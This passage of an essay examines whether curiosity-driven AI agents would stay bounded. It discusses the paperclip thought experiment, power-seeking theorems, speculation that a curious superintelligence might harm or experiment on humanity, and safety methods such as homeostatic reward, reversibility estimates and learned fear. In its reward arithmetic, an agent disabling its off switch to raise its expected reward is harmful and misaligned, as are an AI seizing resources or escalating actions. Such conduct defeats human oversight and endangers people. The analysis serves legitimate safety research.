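Thorstad also offers some evidence from language models. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, saying its goal was to eradicate suffering and save lives. The answer shows that a model can recognise limits its instructions don't state, but a chat answer is weak evidence of what a system would do if it controlled laboratories.

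*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) takes a more resigned view, treating instrumental goals as structural features of AI systems to manage rather than failures to eliminate.

Thorstad's bank example is convincing because he has other values, which complicates the hope about satiable curiosity. That hope is weakest for an agent with another open-ended motive, like the cheesecake eater. But an agent with no other motive also has no sense of fairness to keep it out of the bank. If the designer adds concern for people, much of the restraint comes from that concern.

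### Finite needs and endless ones

An agent that reaches global satiation needs only a finite amount of any resource. If it has 1,000 questions and each takes 5 units of energy to answer, it needs 5,000 units in total. But it may still want its answers quickly, which also takes resources. Suppose each answer is worth 1, an instrument answers one question per step, and γ is 0.99.

| Instruments | Steps needed for all the answers | Value to the agent today |
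|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 634 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The agent would give up a great deal for extra instruments, although it will never want more than 1,000 answers.

A patient agent has the same problem if people might switch it off. With no discounting but a 1 per cent chance of shutdown after each step, the three values are unchanged, because the chance that the agent is still running shrinks at the same rate as the discounted reward did. With one instrument, disabling the off switch would raise the agent's expected reward from 100 to 1,000. Global satiation therefore removes the reason to resist shutdown only once the agent has finished, and until then a finite drive can give it as strong a reason to resist as an endless one.

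An agent with only local satiation never finishes. As it uses up what is nearby, it may need to travel further, build better instruments or find more energy. But the resources it needs at any one time can stay small. Someone who reads a new book every week for a century will read 5,200 books, but will never need more than one book's worth of money and shelf space a week. The people in Jones's dark rooms similarly wanted a certain amount of information per hour rather than as much as possible.

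Unlike this reader, most reinforcement learning agents maximise their total reward, so if each new state earns 1, two exploring robots are twice as good as one, and a million are better still. Endless curiosity creates an enormous appetite for resources when the agent gains from satisfying it faster.

It also matters how few resources the agent needs to make something new. A computer uses very little energy to display new patterns, and an agent that found them interesting might never need the resources of a second planet. But designers work hard to stop agents from being distracted by noisy televisions and meaningless changes of colour. This makes the agents better explorers, but it also removes one of the most harmless and least energy-intensive ways to keep them occupied.

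### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom argues that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. He imagines an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specifications, then check again in case it had made a mistake. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do and loses nothing by checking, it will go on checking and gather more resources to do so.

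The cost of a check strongly affects how many are worth making. Suppose success is worth 1 and the agent starts with a 1 per cent doubt about its count. In one version, each check cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth. In another, doubt falls more slowly, to half the original amount after one check, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on. The table shows the number of worthwhile checks in each version.

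| Cost of each check | Doubt falls tenfold each time | Doubt falls slowly |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 4 | 99 |
| One trillionth | 10 | 99,999 |

If doubt falls quickly, even a tiny downside to checking soon makes the agent stop, but if doubt falls slowly, the downside has to be larger. Either way, it must matter to the agent. Using up other people's electricity won't stop the checks unless the agent has to pay for it or minds using it.

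The agent might also use its resources for something other than counting. Bostrom suggests that an agent concerned only with one small region of space could use the rest of the universe to build defences around that region, or computers to work out how to use the region better. Such building may have no obvious end, because the agent can always imagine a slightly stronger attacker.

Discounting weakens the case for slow projects. Suppose an agent must give up 1 unit of reward now to gain 100 units after 500 steps. With γ = 0.99, the gain is worth only 0.66 today, so the agent turns the project down. With γ = 0.999, it is worth 61, and the agent accepts. But discounting doesn't rule out an endless series of quicker projects. Bostrom points out that the resources gained from a probe launched 100 million years from now are worth almost nothing today, but so are the resources needed to launch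 it. When the time comes, launching it will look as worthwhile as launching one now.

An agent might instead limit its effort by settling for a result that is close to the best. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that if one position gives a perfect agent more power than another, it also gives more power to an agent that is close enough to perfect. A slightly lazy agent therefore has much the same reasons to value power, but the theorem does not guarantee this for a very lazy one. An agent content to be 99 per cent sure of its 32 paperclips would not need to check them. It could still choose an extravagant plan, since such a plan would also make it 99 per cent sure.

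A novelty bonus supports the case for satiation better than a paperclip goal does. Bostrom's agent can't stop working because its goal concerns the state of the world, about which it may be mistaken. A program that gets a bonus for reaching a new state collects it on arrival, and nothing it learns later will take the bonus away. It therefore has no reason to guard the states it has visited or to go back and check that it reached them. An agent rewarded for information gain is closer to Bostrom's, since it may keep monitoring for an event that will almost certainly never happen.

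### Whether curiosity would protect people

Some people hope that a curious machine would spare humanity because humanity is interesting. Schmidhuber, who designed early curious programs, shares this hope but expects the machine's curiosity to be satisfied eventually. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 Scientific American essay, he predicts that some AIs will stay fascinated with life at least until they fully understand it, while most will be more interested in the opportunities in space. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he says, "Once they understand it, they lose interest." He thinks people will then have "some sort of protection through lack of interest", because the AIs will find one another more interesting.

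On this view, curiosity protects people at first and boredom protects them later, but neither is very reassuring. A fascinated scientist may do all kinds of things to an animal, and a bored builder may pave over an anthill without thinking about the ants. Schmidhuber expects AIs to transform the solar system with factories that build copies of themselves. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he says they will go to outer space for the matter and energy to build more and bigger AIs.

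His better argument is that people own so little that an AI wanting energy would do better to look elsewhere, since the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. But an agent that can take the rest of that light may be able to take the last billionth as well. As with the paperclips, even a tiny gain is worth having if the agent loses less by taking it, and an agent that has lost all interest in people doesn't count their deaths as a loss.

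Elon Musk hopes that an AI built to understand the universe would favour humanity, but this depends on the AI's interest lasting. He expressed this hope in an April 2023 Fox News interview, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. By July, he was planning to make the models of his new company, xAI, "maximally curious", according to Fortune (2023). He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, partly because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI taught to be good might become the opposite.

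Musk developed the argument in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI that got rid of humanity would free up enough material for only a very small number of extra robots, and would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. When Patel raised the comparison with chimpanzees, Musk answered that humans could exterminate them but have chosen to protect them in reserves. He called these outcomes probabilities rather than certainties, and he doesn't expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are.

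This argument could hold even if an AI's curiosity about people were largely satisfied. If all the sun's light is worth 1 to the AI, the light that reaches the Earth is worth less than a billionth, so even a very faint remaining interest in people would outweigh it. The argument would fail only if the AI lost all, or almost all, interest in them.

However, the sum compares only two options, leaving people as they are and destroying them for their sunlight. Scott Alexander's reply to Musk, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, describes several others. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might decide that it could study people more efficiently by dissecting a few thousand and then running simulations than by leaving society intact. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*,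 from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that happy, healthy and free people are not an especially efficient means of producing truths. An agent could satisfy a faint interest in humanity with a recording and still take the sunlight.

Alexander also expects interest to run out. He writes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. He imagines that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might find intelligent lizard-people more appealing. Musk seems to accept that machines can get bored. In the same interview with Patel, he suggested limiting the intelligence of a self-driving car's AI, because a very clever AI might get bored of being stuck in a car.

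Patel asked why an AI would find people more interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Musk answered that people are more interesting than rocks, and that copies of the same robot would add little. But Patel pointed out that an AI that wanted variety could build a million different kinds of robots. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, that for an agent that maximises, people would have to be more interesting than every other use of the same resources, not just more interesting than rocks. Even if they were, an AI might rearrange their lives to make them as interesting as possible, in ways they might not enjoy.

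The chimpanzees are also a doubtful precedent. As Patel said, people who try to understand the universe have not tried to expand chimpanzees' territory. And many people who protect chimpanzees do so because they care about them rather than out of curiosity, and that care need not fade once curiosity is satisfied.

### Learning about people and knowing about them

Musk told Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go. Mowshowitz replies that the easiest answer for the AI to make true is "nowhere". Alexander similarly imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It might destroy the solar system, because there would then be nothing left to know about it.

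These objections apply to an agent rewarded for knowing, but less clearly to one rewarded for learning. Suppose humanity has eight equally likely futures. An agent that watches which one happens gains 3 bits of information. If it brings about one of them itself, it knows in advance what will happen and gains nothing by watching. Rewarding information gain therefore gives the agent a reason to leave the outcome undecided, whereas rewarding certainty gives it a reason to force one of the futures to happen.

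But an AI that leaves the future open may still interfere with people. If it keeps disrupting a society, that society may have a thousand possible futures instead of eight, and watching it would then yield about 10 bits. Alexander notes that if the reward is for plain unpredictability, random noise would earn more reward than people do, and an AI might have an incentive to replace them with it. Designers would also have to make sure that training produced the right kind of curiosity, because an AI that explores Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune may look admirably curious during training under any of these definitions.

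### Boredom as something worth having

Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence would have a curiosity drive, but he thinks boredom is one of the best things about people. In a 2009 essay, he listed boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities he would most want an alien species to share. Aliens without boredom might find the most exciting level of the most exciting video game and replay it forever.

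Yudkowsky doesn't think intelligence alone would prevent this. An agent that wants paperclips will end up like the cheesecake eater, repeating the best method it knows once improvements become too hard to find. Boredom may have evolved in people as a means of exploring, he argues, but they now want a steady supply of novelty even when it doesn't help them find anything better.

One reader who disagreed argued that any efficient search avoids going over the same ground, so a clever agent will act as if it were bored while there is still much to find. Yudkowsky has answered that this kind of boredom would still lead to a future people would find worthless, because it ends when there is nothing useful left to discover. Other readers pointed out that plenty of people are happy to play the same racing game thousands of times. These players may notice small differences that an outsider would miss,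 or they may need less novelty than Yudkowsky does.

How soon a curious agent runs out of novelty depends largely on what it counts as the same. Changing the colour of a few pixels doesn't make a game level new to Yudkowsky, but it might to an alien. He also imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game because each one seems different, until it gains access to its own code and sees the same steps running again and again. An agent that notices very small differences could stay content in one room, while a whole planet might not occupy an agent for long if it notices only very large ones.

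Boredom still doesn't reduce a civilisation's desire for resources. A civilisation with enough energy for a million experiences a day might repeat the best one a million times if it never got bored, whereas boredom would lead it to have a million different ones. Most people would agree that the варied future is better, but it uses just as much energy and gives the civilisation just as much reason to want more. A civilisation that gets bored may even want more energy than one that doesn't, because it has to invent new experiences as well as run them. One reader of the essay worried about this, asking whether people who need ever more complex fun should get a larger share of the energy than people who are content with bowling.

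Yudkowsky himself exempts some things from boredom. He writes that people shouldn't tire of breathing, of changing their minds when the evidence changes, or of valuing sentient minds more than paperclips. They should look for novelty only in what they do, make, and find out. A novelty bonus contains no such exemptions. If a designer added one so that the agent went on valuing people after it had learned everything about them, the exemption would make people safer whether or not the agent ever got bored with anything else.

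## Attempts to bound the drive or its actions

A designer who doesn't trust satiation to keep a curious agent safe can limit either what the agent wants or what it may do. A limit on wants, such as a reward with a fixed maximum total, should apply even in situations the designer never imagined. A limit on actions leaves the agent's curiosity unchanged, but it requires the designer or the agent to recognise dangerous actions.

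### Reward as relief from a need

Animals keep their temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow ranges, a process called homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use it to define reward. Each need has an ideal level, and the drive, D, measures how far the animal is from its ideal levels. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

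reward = D(before) − D(after)

Drinking is rewarding to a thirsty animal, but the reward turns negative when the animal drinks past its ideal water level.

The total reward has a simple limit. Over three steps, it is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

When the rewards are added up, the intermediate drive values cancel. Since the drive can't fall below zero, the total reward can't exceed D₀, the drive at the start. An agent can't exceed this limit by letting itself grow thirsty and drinking again, because it loses as much reward while the thirst grows as it gains by quenching it.

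With a discount factor, the total becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

so the agent gets the most reward by keeping its needs low from now on. Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking this reward and staying close to the ideal levels amount to the same thing. Without discounting, the agent would care only about where it ended up, and might stray dangerously far from its ideal levels on the way.

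Even with the limit, the agent must keep finding new things to keep its need for novelty satisfied, like the people in Jones's dark rooms. But the limit makes the stakes small. Suppose the need runs from 0 to 1, the drive is its square, and the need is now at 0.5. If the agent satisfies the need at once and keeps it satisfied, its total reward is 0.25. If the need instead jumps to 1 and stays there, the total is −0.75. The best and worst possible futures therefore differ by only 1, whereas an ordinary novelty bonus of 1 per step adds up to 100 with γ = 0.99.

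These small stakes don't keep the agent away from a one-way door. Suppose going through the door fully satisfies the need and then destroys the agent. If the designer doesn't count the time after the agent's destruction, the door is worth 0.25. Staying can't be worth more, because a need can't be more than fully satisfied, so the agent loses nothing by going through. The designer can prevent this by counting the need as fully unmet from then on, which lowers the door's value to −0.74.

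Keramati and Gutkin's theory covers only rewards with a matching regulatory system in the body, so they do not claim that curiosity works like thirst. They call extending the theory to novelty a key challenge. They also describe how a drive might stop being limited. To explain overeating, they add a constant, T, to the reward for tasty food, however hungry the animal is. In their simulation, an agent with tasty food settled above its ideal level. If novelty carried a similar bonus, with T at 0.1, a thousand discoveries would add 100 to the agent's undiscounted total reward, and that total would no longer have a limit.

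### Learners that miss a bounded target

Pihlakas (2024) argues in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* that bounded goals make AI safer, because an agent that can have too much of something has less reason to take extreme actions to get more of it. Pihlakas tested whether existing programs can learn such goals in a small grid world with food, water and other objects.

In one task, more food was always better, but in others the agent lost points for having too little or too much. Pihlakas trained three standard reinforcement learning methods for about a million steps each, with three network designs per method, and changed the layout of the grid between rounds. The table compares the best of these nine learners with random actions and with rules Pihlakas wrote by hand.

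| Task | Random actions | Best learner | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.90 |
| Eat the right amount | −90.75 | −90.68 | 8.20 |
| Eat and drink the right amounts | −181.76 | −182.10 | 16.12 |

The learners mastered the unlimited goal but did no better than chance on the bounded ones. The handwritten rules show that the bounded tasks were feasible. When the layout stayed the same, the best score for eating the right amount rose only to −72.91. These totals combine the penalties for hunger and overeating, so they don't show which mistake the agents made. Larger networks or longer training might have helped.

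In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) found clearer signs of runaway behaviour in two older language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one task, a model had to keep a number near a target for 100 steps by choosing how much to add at each step. The number also changed at random, by between −5 and +3, so a model that added about 1 per step would have done well. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added, but once the number was more than 10 away from the target, it lost 10 points for each unit of the gap.

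The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then began to add far too much, sometimes in ever larger amounts. In tasks with two goals, they sometimes pursued one and ignored the other. Their context included their whole history of actions and rewards and was far from full. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier answers instead of learning from the results. Some whole runs went well, and newer models may do better. But the escalation was unrelated to boredom or novelty, and a clearly stated limit did not prevent it.

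### An agent that can reset its own needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026), Chase Metoyer tested whether a limit on total reward stops an agent from exploiting that reward. In the first task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent had three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, and the drive was the sum of their squares. Relieving the needs could therefore earn at most 0.75 in a round, while reaching the goal earned up to about 1 more.

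Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. These agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without the action. In a second task, fetching a ball from behind a locked door, agents with the action succeeded in none of their 20 runs, while agents without it succeeded in all 20.

The agents failed even though reaching the goal would have earned them more. On 200 layouts of the first task, the best solutions Metoyer checked always earned at least 1.46 after discounting, while an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. In these solutions, the agent pressed the reset once or twice and still reached the goal. The trained agents earned only about 0.7.

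The agents did not learn to exploit the reset button either. Their choices stayed close to random, and in two of the four settings they pressed the reset less often than random choice would have. Most had reached the goal by chance early in training but never learned to do it reliably. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that an agent acting at random already presses the reset often enough to collect most of the 0.75, and that these frequent small rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

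A charge for each press restored the task. The table shows the results for one version of the first task.

| Charge per press | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had predicted that the charge of 0.1 would fail, with only about 3 of 20 runs succeeding. On a simplified grid, a perfect planner would have stopped pressing at a charge of just over 0.01. Agents with a charge of 0.1 still learned more slowly than those without the reset.

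The needs did help agents that could not reset them. In the same version of the task, agents with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. The help came from the rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, which hinted at the solution. Agents learned just as fast when Metoyer stopped the needs from growing back. With only the need for new views, agents succeeded in 11 of 20 runs if the need grew slowly and in none if it grew faster. Agents with an ordinary novelty bonus, renewed each round, succeeded in 17 of 20. Satiation therefore gave no exploration benefit of its own, and a designer who wants a good explorer has little reason to choose it.

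Fast-growing needs also caused problems without a reset. When each need grew by a thirtieth per step, 18 of 20 agents in the first task ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. This relieved one need but left the other two largely unmet, so these agents earned much less than they could have. In the second task, agents stopped doing this before training ended.

These results are evidence against the idea that a reward is safe because its total is limited. The limit removed the incentive to abandon the task, but the agents failed at it anyway. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about drastic novelty because it offered the agents nothing dangerous or permanent. None of them turned to anything more extreme, and those with the reset satisfied their needs without finding anything new.

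An agent like this may still be dangerous, because it acts almost at random. Suppose it visits a ledge ten times, and one of its seven possible actions there is fatal. If it chooses at random each time, it has a 79 per cent chance of dying, even though its curiosity would be satisfied almost the whole time.

### Learning which actions can be undone

Limits on action target dangerous actions directly. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) developed a way for an agent to use the order of events to learn which actions are irreversible. A vase is always whole before it is broken, but a door can be open or closed first. The method takes two observations from the same run, shuffles them, and trains a neural network to tell which came first. If the network can predict the order with high confidence, the change is probably hard to undo.

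Nobody has to label the dangerous actions. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* points out that identifying them would normally require knowledge of physics, but the agent doesn't need that knowledge.

Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that their estimate is never less than half the true probability that the agent, acting as usual, will return to where it was. An estimate of 0.05 therefore means the probability is at most 0.10, but a high estimate gives no such guarantee.

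A low estimate may also be a false alarm, because the agent may not have learned how to undo the action. Suppose an action can be undone only by a specific sequence of five steps, and the agent tries each possible action at least 10 per cent of the time. The proof then guarantees only that the estimate is at least 1 in 200,000, so a reversible action could look almost irreversible. Habits cause a similar problem. If an agent always visits the kitchen before the bedroom, the network may treat going back to the kitchen as impossible.

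Grinsztajn and colleagues use estimates of reversibility in two ways. One version of their agent is penalized for actions that seem irreversible. This steers its exploration toward actions it can undo, though it may still take an irreversible one if the reward is large enough. The other version rejects actions that seem irreversible and samples again until it finds an acceptable one, which restricts what the agent does without changing its curiosity.

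In simple test tasks, their agents learned never to fail and caused no side effects, even without a task reward. The method also made exploration more efficient in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. The 2026 trap experiment by Shaik and Venkataraman, described earlier, also suggests that irreversibility is the right target.

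However, a strict ban on irreversible actions would rule out many useful ones. For example, an agent could not use the single-use keys in Montezuma's Revenge. Grinsztajn and colleagues let the designer choose how strict to be, and suggest allowing no irreversible actions where human safety is at stake.

The more serious problem for a curious agent is an action that nobody has tried, such as going through a new door. The network learns from what came before and after an event, so it has no data on what follows an untried action. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that an agent can behave safely from its first step if its network has already trained on earlier recordings. But this only helps if someone else has tried something similar and the recording survived.

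*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for other reasons. The method compares events only within a fixed stretch of time, so it can miss ways back that take longer. It also applies the same threshold everywhere, even though some environments call for more caution. *Learning to Undo* replaces the network with a running estimate for each action in each state, based on whether the agent has recently managed to return. It also adds a rollback step so that a bad move doesn't distort later learning. Rollback is useful in a simulation, but it can't restore a physical robot that has driven off a cliff.

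### Making traps worse than anything else

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses estimates of reversibility to change how an agent values its future. If p is the estimated probability that a state is reversible, the value of moving there is

p × ordinary value + (1 − p) × (lowest possible reward − ε) / (1 − γ)

where ε is a small positive number. The last part is slightly worse than getting the lowest possible reward for ever. An agent that is certain a state is irreversible will therefore prefer any reversible alternative, however dull.

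This would change the choice at the earlier one-way door, which paid 1 for its novelty and nothing afterwards. With a lowest reward of 0, ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the value of going through is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

If the agent knows the door is irreversible, p is 0 and leaving is worth −1, so it will stay even after its novelty bonus has fallen to zero. But if it wrongly estimates p at 0.6, leaving is worth 0.2, and it will leave once its surroundings yield less than 0.002 reward per step. Satiation therefore makes the agent more vulnerable to errors in the estimate, because an agent that still found its surroundings interesting would have stayed despite the error.

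The method also needs examples of states known to be reversible or irreversible, so the agent sometimes has to ask a person. The safety of the design therefore depends partly on who answers, as it does with the mentors described earlier.

### Charging for side effects and lost options

A designer can also penalize an agent for the changes it makes or the options it gives up. If an agent can reach 100 rooms and an action cuts it off from 40 of them, the penalty might be 0.4 times a fixed weight. Turner's 2022 thesis on power-seeking develops a related penalty for changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. In simple grids and in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, this penalty led agents to act cautiously and keep their options open.

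Such a penalty redirects curiosity only if it is larger than the attraction of whatever lies behind the door. If an agent's present surroundings have become completely dull and γ = 0.99, a penalty of just over 1 would keep it from a door that gives a reward of 1 once and nothing more. But leaving for the rich new region in the earlier example was worth 50.5, so the penalty would have to exceed that. If the possible reward has no limit, no fixed penalty will always be enough.

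Pihlakas similarly argues that an unlimited goal can outweigh any kind of safety goal that is simply added to it. Pihlakas proposes penalties that grow exponentially as the agent strays further from a safe range, so that the agent can trade away a little safety but not a lot.

A bounded drive makes this problem easier. With the homeostatic need for novelty described above, the values of the best and worst futures differ by at most 1, so a penalty of just over 1 would outweigh the appeal of going through any door. The designer would not have to guess how interesting the other side might be. But this calculation assumes that the agent plans well, and Metoyer's agents often failed to choose the most rewarding action.

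Penalties for side effects also depend on what counts as a change. An agent penalized whenever a room becomes inaccessible might stop people from locking their own doors, unless the penalty covers only changes the agent causes. If the penalty covers access to rooms but not their contents, the agent could smash every vase without being penalized. A careful agent also has to make some changes to be useful, such as moving a parcel to deliver it. The designer must decide which options are worth preserving, much as the designer of a novelty bonus must decide which states count as new.

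### Learned fear

Even an agent that has encountered a danger may forget it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, explain that once a neural network trained on recent experience has learned to avoid disasters, examples of them gradually disappear from its training data. Its behaviour can then drift until it makes the same mistake again. A self-driving car with this flaw would have to hit pedestrians occasionally to retain what it had learned about avoiding them.

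Their remedy is a second network that learns to recognise danger. Whenever a disaster happens, the program stores the last few states before it in a permanent danger file, and it keeps a separate file of safe states. The second network trains on equal numbers from both files and estimates F, the probability that a disaster will soon follow. The program then lowers the value of each state by

λ × F

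where λ sets the strength of the fear.

Lipton and colleagues prove that accurate fear reduces an agent's reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters danger. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy enters the danger zone at most 1 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.5, the agent's average reward falls by at most 0.005. This guarantee would be weaker for the agents that jumped over skulls in Montezuma's Revenge, because the most novelty remained in dangerous places, and avoiding them would deprive the agents of much of the novelty they were rewarded for finding.

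In one test, an agent on a hill earned more reward higher up but fell off if it went too far. An ordinary agent learned to stay on the hill, then forgot and kept falling. All the agents with learned fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari game Asteroids, agents with learned fear lost fewer lives and scored higher.

In Seaquest, another Atari game, agents with fear scored higher but lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been trading lives for points. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, some agents learned to fear only the last five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to prevent the fall, so Lipton and colleagues stored the last 20 moves instead.

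Learned fear could work well with fading curiosity, because the agent would start to avoid danger it had already experienced as the novelty bonus shrank. Suppose a spot beside a skull carries a 30 per cent chance of disaster and the fear weight λ is 0.5, so fear lowers the spot's value by 0.15. On the first visit, a novelty bonus of 1 outweighs this penalty. After 100 visits, the 1/√n bonus is only 0.1, which is less than the penalty, and the agent would rather be in a familiar corridor. For people on the virtual plank, fear faded along with excitement, but this agent's fear lasts as long as its danger file does.

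The danger file wouldn't help with a fatal door the agent had never tried, because it contains only disasters that have already happened. An agent that dies in its first disaster can't use the file. Lipton's agents could learn from their deaths because their games restarted. Two of the 2026 methods described earlier, Golden Handcuffs and *From Curiosity to Caution*, could keep an agent away from a door it has never seen anyone use, because they treat unfamiliarity itself as a reason for caution.
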